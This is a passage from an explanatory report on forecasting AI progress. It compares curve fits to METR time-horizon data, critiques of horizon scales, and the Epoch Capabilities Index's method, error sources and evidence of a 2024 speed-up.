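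Moss compared the four curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores were too close to show which was best. The curves nearly coincide over the period with data and separate only afterwards. The table gives Moss's average dates for reaching two horizons, with 95% intervals.

| Curve for ability | One working month | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
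| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The choice of curve adds more uncertainty than the error in the doubling time. The exponential and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. For the longer horizon, the exponential row alone gives an interval of a little over two years, which excludes the average dates of all the other curves.

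Moss did not fit two joined exponentials, because the Time Horizon 1.1 results hardly reach back beyond the release of o1, around which he would have placed the break. Kwa replied that METR had older results going back to GPT-2, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole series best. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but a visible kink appeared that a single smooth curve had trouble following. The kink is some evidence that the change was sudden rather than gradual, and it agrees with Epoch AI's result.

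Moss's intervals also don't account for errors in the human task times. If the estimated times for the longest tasks were consistently too high or too low, the curve would bend up or down at its most recent end, where the four shapes begin to differ.

### A levelling-off curve and the horizons measured since

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the growth might already be slowing. They fitted two levelling-off curves to METR's original horizons for 15 frontier models, the newest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. They wanted to show that the exponential forecast was fragile, and did not claim to have a reliable forecast of their own.

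Their simpler curve is a single S-shape:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂),

where γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, on 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at that point. METR's horizons for o3 in April and Grok 4 in July were 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

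The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve, though, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squares. Putting GPT-2's horizon at two minutes instead of two seconds, an error of nearly six doublings, adds only 4. So the S-curve fits the last year or so closely, but the first five years have almost no effect on it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

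Their more complex curve separates two technologies, the base model and its training in reasoning:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r),

where b and r are S-curves over time and r counts only for reasoning models. While both are far below their ceilings, both grow exponentially and their growth rates add up. As each one levels off, its contribution to the growth rate disappears. In this account, exponential progress has continued because reasoning took over when base models slowed down, and it will end unless another breakthrough follows. The fit put the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

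Horizons measured since then rule out the simple S-curve. Seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but its interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, was too wide to rule out the curve. GPT-5.2 followed with about 5.9 hours, according to Metavert, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about 12. These later figures come from the revised tasks, which gave GPT-5 a horizon 55% longer than before. Raising the curve's ceiling by 55% brings it to about 5.2 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts just above that, and the interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours.

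The two-part curve is harder to reject because it predicts almost the same horizons as METR's long-run trend for the first half of 2026, and both predictions were too low. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at seven months per doubling gives about six hours in early July, but Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May. After its last inflection point, the curve can rise less than fourfold, since reasoning and the base model each have less than one doubling left. That puts its ceiling somewhere below 24 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, but they used new and harder tasks, so their result doesn't conclusively rule out the curve.

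A similar curve with a higher ceiling could still fit all of these results. If the ceiling were ten times the newest horizons, growth would have slowed by only about 10% so far, too little to detect. The new measurements rule out a levelling-off in 2025 or early 2026, but not a later one.

### Faster-than-exponential growth and the AI Futures model

Kwa and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually. An AI system that succeeded at least 50% of the time on every task human experts can do, however long the task takes them, would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so they reason that growth must become faster than exponential before such a system arrives. Another possible reason is that AI systems are starting to speed up AI research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October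 2026* (2026) examines at one company.

Neither argument establishes when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and long-range forecasts depend heavily on both. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts partly on METR's trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" in the group's model sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is compared with the one before. In his statement on METR's site, Kwa notes that changing this setting can move the forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder, an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. He adds that there is little data on what the setting should be.

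A simplified version shows where the sensitivity comes from. Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Then N doublings take

T × (1 − r^N)/(1 − r) months,

or simply T × N if r is 1. If r is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − r) months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and a doubling time of four months, and uses Moss's target of 125 working years, which is 14.3 doublings away.

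| Each doubling compared with the last | Years to 125 working years |
|---|---|
| 15% shorter | 2.0 |
| 10% shorter | 2.6 |
| 5% shorter | 3.5 |
| Equally long | 4.8 |
| 5% longer | 6.8 |
| 10% longer | 9.8 |

A 10% change in r compounds over 14 doublings, so the longest wait in the table is nearly five times the shortest. The same 10% change is hard to see in a short stretch of past data. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the curve over five doublings stays within 0.33 doublings, or a factor of 1.26, of a straight line between its two ends. A single model's score is typically further from the trend than that, so data that fit a straight line well are compatible with a wait of either two and a half years or five.

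The data can't settle whether the trend curves upward, so forecasters rely on judgement. Greenblatt gave a 10 to 15% chance that upward curvature would halve the average doubling time, from an expected 170 days, before models reached an 80% horizon of one month. He reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance at about 35%.

Greenblatt's first reason was that an exponential still fitted well after many doublings and is the simpler curve. By the calculation above, this is good evidence against a sharp bend but not against a mild one. His other reasons concern how general the skills for long tasks are. He thinks the skills people use for a project of several months are also enough for one of several years, but the skills for a task of a day or a week are not enough for one of several months. On this view, growth should speed up only once models can handle projects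 of several months, and he expects AI systems' skills to become this general at longer task lengths than people's do.

Moss also tried to estimate directly when the horizon would become infinite, using a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimated date barely differed from the prior, so METR's results contained almost no information about the date.

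## Whether equal steps on the time-horizon scale mean equal progress

The curves that forecasters fit to METR's trend differ in whether later doublings come faster or slower than earlier ones. Comparing doublings this way treats one from 3 to 6 minutes as being as much progress as one from 5 to 10 hours. If some doublings are much easier than others, the growth rate of horizons can change while AI models improve at a steady pace.

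In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), UC Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty.

### A flexible curve from task length to difficulty

METR's logistic method assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount whenever the task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian started from a version that METR had found to predict best, in which this amount is the same for every AI model:

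log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t,

where t is the task length, α is the AI model's ability and β is a constant.

Their Model 1 replaces log₂ t with a smooth curve, f(log₂ t), which gives the difficulty of tasks of length t. The curve can never fall, but it can be steep in some places and flat in others. All 26 AI models share the curve, so all their results help determine its shape. METR had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each AI model, and these predicted no better than the straight line.

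Model 2 also gives each task a difficulty of its own. It works in four steps.

1. The curve f gives the average difficulty of tasks of a certain length.
2. Each family of similar tasks is harder or easier than that average by some amount, and each task differs from its family by a further amount.
3. An AI model's log-odds of success are its ability minus β times the task's difficulty.
4. Repeated attempts by one AI model at one task tend to have the same result, so they count as less evidence than independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%.

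The 50% horizon is the task length at which an AI model would have a 50% chance of succeeding on a new task, averaged over the easier and harder tasks of that length.

A more flexible curve can fit data better just by following the noise, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks left out of the fit. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group using models fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, two that measure the error in the predicted success rates and two that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. Using each score with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons.

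Both models did better than the straight line in all 12. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those from GPT-4's generation. For most individual AI models the improvement was within the margin of error, and for the strongest AI models all three methods gave nearly the same curve.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

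As an invented example, suppose that ability grows by one unit every six months, and that difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling of task length in the flat stretch and by 1 unit per doubling above it. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the horizon would take four months to go from 3 to 30 minutes and 20 months to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An analyst who looked only at horizons would conclude that progress had slowed to a fifth of its earlier pace.

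The paper doesn't establish why the stretch is flat. Part of the reason may be that people spend time reading instructions and working out how to submit, which makes a short task longer without making it much harder for an AI model.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their fits don't use release dates, so the method can't have produced the trend. They also found that METR's horizons match Model 2's estimates of ability more closely than Model 2's own time horizons, which suggests that METR's horizons measure something slightly different from what the name implies. Rescaled to match METR's chart, the ability estimates almost coincided with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996).

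They say this is because the straight-line method estimates each AI model's ability from its results on all the tasks, and the flat stretch is a small enough part of the range that the estimate is still about right. Equal steps on METR's chart are therefore close to equal steps in ability, in the sense that each doubling of the time horizon raises the log-odds of success by about the same amount on every task. If β in the odds equation is between 0.6 and 1, as for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 to 2.

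The flat stretch therefore distorts the horizon levels more than the growth rate. An AI model with a published horizon of 10 minutes may not succeed on half of all 10-minute tasks, but its position in the trend is still informative. For readers who want to avoid horizons, Nguyen and Fithian plot success rates at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against release date. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, another sign that these tasks are about equally hard for AI.

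Forecasts beyond the current tasks are less secure because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours, and a straight-line fit would not reveal a change. Going from 30 hours to one working month (167 hours) takes 2.5 doublings, or 10 months at four months per doubling. With the same growth in ability, it would take 5 months if each doubling of length added half as much difficulty as before, and 20 months if it added twice as much.

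### The argument that scores support only rankings

Nguyen and Fithian estimate ability on a scale where equal steps are equal changes in the log-odds of passing METR's tasks. One critic argued in August 2026 that these need not be equal steps in capability, and that no existing measure of AI has steps that are. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that a point on a benchmark, a doubling of the time horizon or a point on an index that combines many benchmarks is always the same gain in capability. If the critic is right, scores can show which AI model is better, but not how much better, so they can't show how fast AI is improving.

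A test score is an imperfect measure of some skill, and that skill is an imperfect measure of what people care about. Scores can still rank people if all three tend to rise together. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But we could say how much better only if both relationships were almost exact, and hardly anyone would conclude from these scores that the first person is 50% better at maths.

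The critic applies this to time horizons. On METR's test, each additional 6 percentage points of tasks passed adds about one doubling to the horizon, so the same results look like steady growth in percentages and exponential growth in hours. Research on human test-takers suggests that the time a person needs rises roughly exponentially with a task's difficulty. Steady growth in AI ability would then produce exponential growth in horizons, because horizons are measured by how long tasks take people.

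If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be a bigger advance than everything AI research had achieved up to Opus 4.5. This odd result is a good objection to reading capability from a chart in hours, but a much weaker objection to reading it from a logarithmic chart, where the same step is only 1.3 doublings.

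The critic also suggests that the speed-up in 2024 could come partly from the test. METR's shortest tasks, which take people seconds, come from a different collection than most of the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong AI models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look faster once AI models reached them. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models can't be used to test this, because in them success on every task is equally sensitive to ability. If the critic is right, comparing the current growth rate with the one before 2023 is misleading. The current rate is less affected, because frontier models since GPT-4 have had horizons within the range of the longer tasks.

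### What a scale in human time can still support

A scale can be useful without measuring ability in equal steps. In AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, David Rein of METR says the researchers wanted a single scale for comparing AI models released years apart, one that connected directly to real work. Benchmarks had mostly become harder by using questions that fewer people could answer. AI models learned to solve olympiad mathematics problems but still struggled with tasks like booking a flight. The researchers measured human time instead of expertise to get closer to measuring the ability to carry out work with many steps. In his statement for METR, Kwa likewise describes the horizon as an intuitive way to compare AI with people.

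A claim about when AI models will reach a given horizon doesn't depend on equal steps meaning equal progress. Suppose a forecaster predicts that by 2030 an AI model will succeed on half of the 167-hour tasks in a test like METR's. Stretching or squeezing the scale between 1 hour and 167 hours doesn't change when a model first does this. Similarly, a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks can still show when water reaches its boiling point, though not how quickly it is warming. Cotra could tell within weeks that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering were too low, without knowing how much capability a doubling represents.

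To extend a trend line, forecasters need a scale on which past progress looks regular. But they can choose that scale by how well it predicts later results, whether or not its steps are equal in any deeper sense. This reply therefore works for most of METR's claims, but not for statements such as "AI improved twice as much this year as last year", which require equal steps.

A theory of why AI models fail could provide grounds for treating equal steps as equal progress. Rein discusses an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who assumed that an AI model has a constant chance of making a fatal error for each minute of human work in a task. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon would mean that the error rate had halved, however long the horizon already was.

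The evidence does not fit this simple theory well. Rein says the logistic curve fitted METR's data better, though he isn't sure how much that should count against the simpler theory. A more serious problem is that Nguyen and Fithian found 2-minute and 30-minute tasks to be almost equally difficult. With a constant error rate, an AI model that succeeds on half of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 0.003% of 30-minute tasks (0.5¹⁵).

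### A horizon based on human reliability

Changing the definition of the horizon can change its growth rate, even with the same tasks and AI models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. It argues against requiring a 50% success rate at every length, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. A curve fitted to METR's human results gives a success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks and, when extrapolated, about 3% on month-long tasks.

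| | 50% horizon | Human-reliability horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate required | 50% at every length | The timed people's rate at each length |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 269 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 444 billion minutes |
| Doubling time, before Opus 4.5 | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Projected one-month horizon | November 2030 | December 2026 |

(The post's figures imply a month of about 720 hours, not METR's 167 working hours.)

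Switching from a 50% to an 80% success rate had no such effect, but both definitions require the same success rate at every task length. Human reliability falls as tasks get longer, so a standard based on it gets lower as an AI model's horizon grows.

In the fitted curves, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.58 for GPT-5 but only 0.39 for the people, whose 50% horizon is 98 minutes. At 137 minutes, GPT-5's log-odds are 0 and the people's are about −0.19. GPT-5's lead shrinks by 0.19 with each further doubling, so the curves meet about one doubling later, near 269 minutes.

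Suppose a newer AI model has a 50% horizon twice as long as GPT-5's and a curve of the same steepness. Its log-odds are then 0.58 higher at every task length, and it takes 0.58/0.19, or about three, more doublings of task length to erase that extra lead. Each doubling of the 50% horizon thus means about three doublings of the human-reliability horizon, which turns a doubling time of 6.8 months into about 2.2 months. The new definition alone could account for most of the difference between 6.8 and 1.9 months.

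The rest may come from AI models' curves becoming flatter, and so more like the human curve. In the discussion of the post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a reader objected that the steepness had not changed consistently from model to model. The author agreed that the trend was noisy, but replied that it just reached statistical significance for OpenAI's models.

When two curves are nearly parallel, small errors can greatly shift the point where they meet. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was steeper than the human one by only about 0.02 per doubling, so the curves meet 30 doublings beyond its 50% horizon, and measuring the horizon at that point gives 444 billion minutes. If the difference were 0.04, they would meet only 15 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, and the result would be about 10 million minutes. Errors of that size are realistic, since METR later corrected a mistake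 that had made all the AI models' curves slightly too flat. The author also warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally.

The human results are weak as well. Rein says people failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, including boredom, technical problems and inexperience with a particular tool. Some may have given up early to move on to tasks where they were more likely to earn a bonus. The post therefore recalculates the horizons using a hypothetical group that succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon drops by a factor of about 12 billion, to 35.9 minutes, while that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, drops by a factor of 11, from 440 minutes to 39.4. So the choice of people introduces an error that differs between models, and here it reversed their ranking.

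The 50% horizon is better for measuring the pace of progress because its standard stays the same as AI models improve. It also suits someone who needs to know whether a model meets a fixed level of reliability. Human reliability matters more to an employer choosing between an AI model and a person for a task, but it is easier to make that choice by comparing their success rates at the relevant task length. On 16-hour tasks, the fitted curves give a success rate of about 33% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 22% for the people METR timed and 50% for the hypothetical stronger group.

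## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one growth rate from many benchmarks

A time horizon depends on one collection of tasks, so a fault in those tasks can affect every model's score. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and used it to estimate how fast AI models are improving.

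### Placing models that took different tests on one scale

Models released years apart rarely have scores on the same benchmarks. The paper's data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contain only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Raw percentages from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, because scoring 60% on an easy benchmark may take less ability than scoring 20% on a hard one.

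Ho and colleagues assume that a score depends on one number for the model and two for the benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the tasks are about equally difficult, because scores go from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability. The equation has the same form as METR's logistic curve, but it treats a whole benchmark as a single question, and the difficulty comes from models' scores instead of human times. A program fits all the values of C, D and α together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't assume any trend over time.

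The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if you add 1 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit is about 24 index points.

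A single model can link two tests. In an invented example, three models come out a year apart, and only the second takes both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 73% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| Newest | – | 73% |

Let the easy test have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's capability then equals the log-odds of its score on that test, which is 1 for the oldest model and 2 for the middle one. On the hard test, the middle model's log-odds are −1, so if that test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty must be 3. The newest model has log-odds of 1 on the hard test, which gives it a capability of 4. It is therefore 3 units above the oldest model, although the two never took the same test.

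This result depends on the slope of the hard test, which can't be determined from one shared model. If the slope is 2 instead of 1, the test's difficulty is 2.5 and the newest model's capability is 3. Capability then rises by 1 unit each year, whereas with a slope of 1 it rises by 1 unit in the first year and 2 in the next, so progress seems to double in speed. Testing the oldest model on the hard test would settle the question by adding a second shared model. It should score 12% if the slope is 1 and 5% if the slope is 2. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, partly to make such links reliable.

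### What pooling does to errors

Suppose a model's score on each benchmark has an error of typical size u that is peculiar to that benchmark, and an error of size s that all benchmarks share. Averaged over k benchmarks, the typical error is

√(s² + u²/k).

If u is 6 index points and s is 2, one benchmark gives an error of 6.3 points, four give 3.6, and sixteen give 2.5. Adding more benchmarks can't reduce the error below 2 points, the value of s.

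No single benchmark is responsible for the growth trend. Ho and colleagues recalculated the growth rate 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

Pooling also helps when a single test is too easy or too hard to distinguish between models. WinoGrande can't show whether o3 is better than o1, because both would get nearly everything right, and FrontierMath can't rank models that all score zero on it. A series built from many tests can keep tracking progress after models saturate any one of them, provided that enough models take both the old tests and the new ones.

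The joins between benchmarks are least reliable for the newest ones. Few models have done well on these, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates their difficulty. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in an analysis of data up to December 2025 and 153.3 in one from September 2026. Meta's older Llama 3-70B went from 119.1 to 122.6. The earlier analysis also covered more old models, which may explain some of these increases. Anyone who checks a forecast in index points should therefore take all the scores from the same version.

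### Errors that all the benchmarks share

If companies train their models to do well on benchmarks, scores may rise on many of them at once. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing 9 recent benchmarks on which leading companies report results with 10 on which they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equal to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference could be due to chance.

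A constant gap of 0.12 units would not affect the growth rate. Even if the whole gap had opened in one year, it would account for only about a fifth of that year's growth. But the comparison can't detect training that improves scores on both groups. For example, a company that trains on thousands of programming exercises will probably do better on programming tests it never mentions.

The choice of which benchmarks people build is harder to check. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The mix matters because models have different strengths. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. If new benchmarks increasingly test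 programming, models that are good at programming will rise in the index even if their other abilities don't improve. Testing more models won't remove this error, which favours some models over others.

### The growth rate and the change in 2024

Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 index points a year, or roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they added the sparse results from before 2023, the estimate fell to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The two intervals barely overlap, so the estimate depends on the starting date more than either interval reflects. A change in the rate of improvement would explain the difference.

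To look for one, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with a single bend to the frontier models. The best place for the bend was April 2024, when growth went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar analysis of 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025:

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
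| Growth after the bend (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both scores were moderately better for the bent line, and one implies that the data favour the bend by a factor of about 6. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 models, the bent line scored better in 80 to 90% of the resamples, depending on the score. The evidence is probably a little weaker than these results suggest, because Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and the penalty treats the date as one ordinary parameter.

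The bend comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI regards as the likely cause. The two parts of the line have to meet, which may explain the early bend. If reasoning models started with a jump, the line would have to steepen before their release to account for it.

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis avoids this problem by fitting a separate line to each kind of model. Record-setting reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, while other models improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line starts nearly 5 points above the other line. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in February 2024, so a jump in September 2024 would appear as a bend in early 2024.

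The estimate of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, however. GPT-4 scored 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later, scored 126.5. Over the following year, models without reasoning training gained 11 points. A line fitted without GPT-4 rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, which reduces the speed-up from a factor of 2.2 to 1.3. Part of the speed-up in 2024 was therefore the end of a pause, and the speed-up began before reasoning models existed.

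The recent rate is better established. The 13 record-setting reasoning models lie close to a straight line, from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and an ordinary 95% interval for the slope is about 12.8 to 15.6 points a year. This interval ignores errors in the scale itself. GPT-5 has exactly 150 points by definition, and the uncertainty in other scores grows with distance from it, reaching about 3 points either way for Claude Fable 5. Errors that grow this way directly change the estimated slope. Based on those two models alone, growth since GPT-5 was 15 points a year, with a 90% interval of 11 to 19.

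Epoch AI projected an index of about 168 for the next record-setting model in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change that month to a Bayesian model with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration early, such as one caused by AI systems doing AI research. They simulated data in which capability grows steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast. A typical run had 60 models a year and 30 benchmarks, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They reconstructed the capabilities from the scores, fitted a line with one bend, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

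With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose the method never misses a real acceleration, and there is a 10% chance that one has occurred. An alarm then raises that chance to only 23% (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38)). Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. False alarms do more harm if a growth rate triggers a company's safety measures, and Anthropic tracks its own models with an index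 of this kind.

Two or three months is also optimistic for real data. In the simulation, about 15 models come out every three months, all close to the same trend. In Epoch AI's real data since September 2024, a new record came only about every seven weeks. The detector would have missed the 2024 change in the real data because the estimated speed-up was a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. The interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so it means very little that the estimate fell below the threshold rather than above it.

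### Efficiency gains, a rate with a very wide range

The same paper contains a growth rate that is far less certain. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing power, and Ho and colleagues wanted to know how quickly the requirement falls. They assumed that

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the computing power used for training, k is the gain in capability from more computing power, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing power needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about 6 a year. The range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

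Most of this uncertainty comes from k. To estimate it, the researchers needed families of models that differ in computing power but not in algorithms, and they found only three, with four models each. LLaMA 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and an efficiency gain of 20 times a year, while the other two gave 0.18 and 0.20 and gains of 4 to 5 times a year. The formula divides by k and then takes an exponential, so a modest error in k becomes a large error in the result. A cruder method, which looks for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing power, gave estimates from 2 to 400 times a year.

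Estimating overall growth takes only scores and release dates, but splitting it into causes requires a second slope, estimated from very few models. At fixed computing power, better algorithms add between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, so they could account for anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine tenths of the total growth of 0.55 units a year.

### Fitting 298 metrics separately

Instead of pooling benchmarks, an analyst can fit a trend to each measure and report those that fit well. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* does this for 298 metrics of AI, including test results, investment, patents and chip production. It keeps a metric only if the exponential fit meets four conditions:

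- The line accounts for at least half of the variation in the logarithms.
- The doubling time is positive.
- Both ends of its confidence interval are positive.
- The interval is narrower than twice the doubling time.

These conditions left 158 metrics. The paper shows 12 of them, with doubling times ranging from 3.3 months (the shrinking size of the smallest model that passes a certain score on a test) to 37 months (new industrial robots in China).

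Each doubling time may be a fair estimate for its own metric, but the collection can't show how common exponential growth is in AI. The second condition removes every shrinking metric. The fourth is stricter than it looks because it requires the slope to be at least 1.6 times its margin of error. If the margin of error is a fraction r of the slope, the interval for the doubling time is 2r/(1−r²) times as wide as the doubling time, and keeping this ratio below 2 requires r to be less than 0.62. A slow-growing metric can therefore fail even when it is no noisier than a fast-growing one that passes.

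The filter also exaggerates the growth of slow metrics that pass. Suppose many metrics truly grow by 0.30 doublings a year and each estimate has a standard error of 0.15. Only estimates above 0.48, about 12% of them, meet the fourth condition, and their average is 0.55. A reader who saw only these would think the metrics double every 22 months instead of every 40.

Passing the filter also does not show that growth is exponential, since other rising curves can easily meet the same conditions. Three of the 12 metrics pass with only five or six data points, and their fits account for more than 90% of the variation.

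Epoch AI also selects its data, but by criteria other than the shape of the trend. It chooses benchmarks that are diverse, widely used and not yet saturated, and fits the trend to models that set a record when they came out. Some of those records are partly due to lucky scores, which raises the whole line but doesn't necessarily change its slope. More frequent releases could also look like faster progress, so for its April 2026 report Epoch AI repeated the analysis with other ways of choosing and spacing the data, and reached the same main conclusions.

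### Whether time horizons confirm the index

Capability scores from the index predict METR's time horizons well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models with both measurements, and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, growth of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, which matches METR's fitted trend since 2023.

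This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conversion comes from METR's own horizons. Any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will also be strongly correlated. Models released after the paper provide a better test. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the index rose by 13.2 points, which converts to 2.6 doublings, while METR's estimates rose by 3.6 doublings. Using the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 would reduce the 3.6 to 2.4. The two measures are consistent if the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is too high, as most of METR's checks suggest.

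Both measures show a speed-up in 2024. Ho and colleagues compare their factor of 1.95 with the 1.75 implied by the fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four. The critic who argued that scores support only rankings thinks the same fault could have produced both results. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and reasoning, just as companies were training models for such work. The new benchmarks' slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. METR's test similarly joins two sets of tasks, the shortest ones and the rest.

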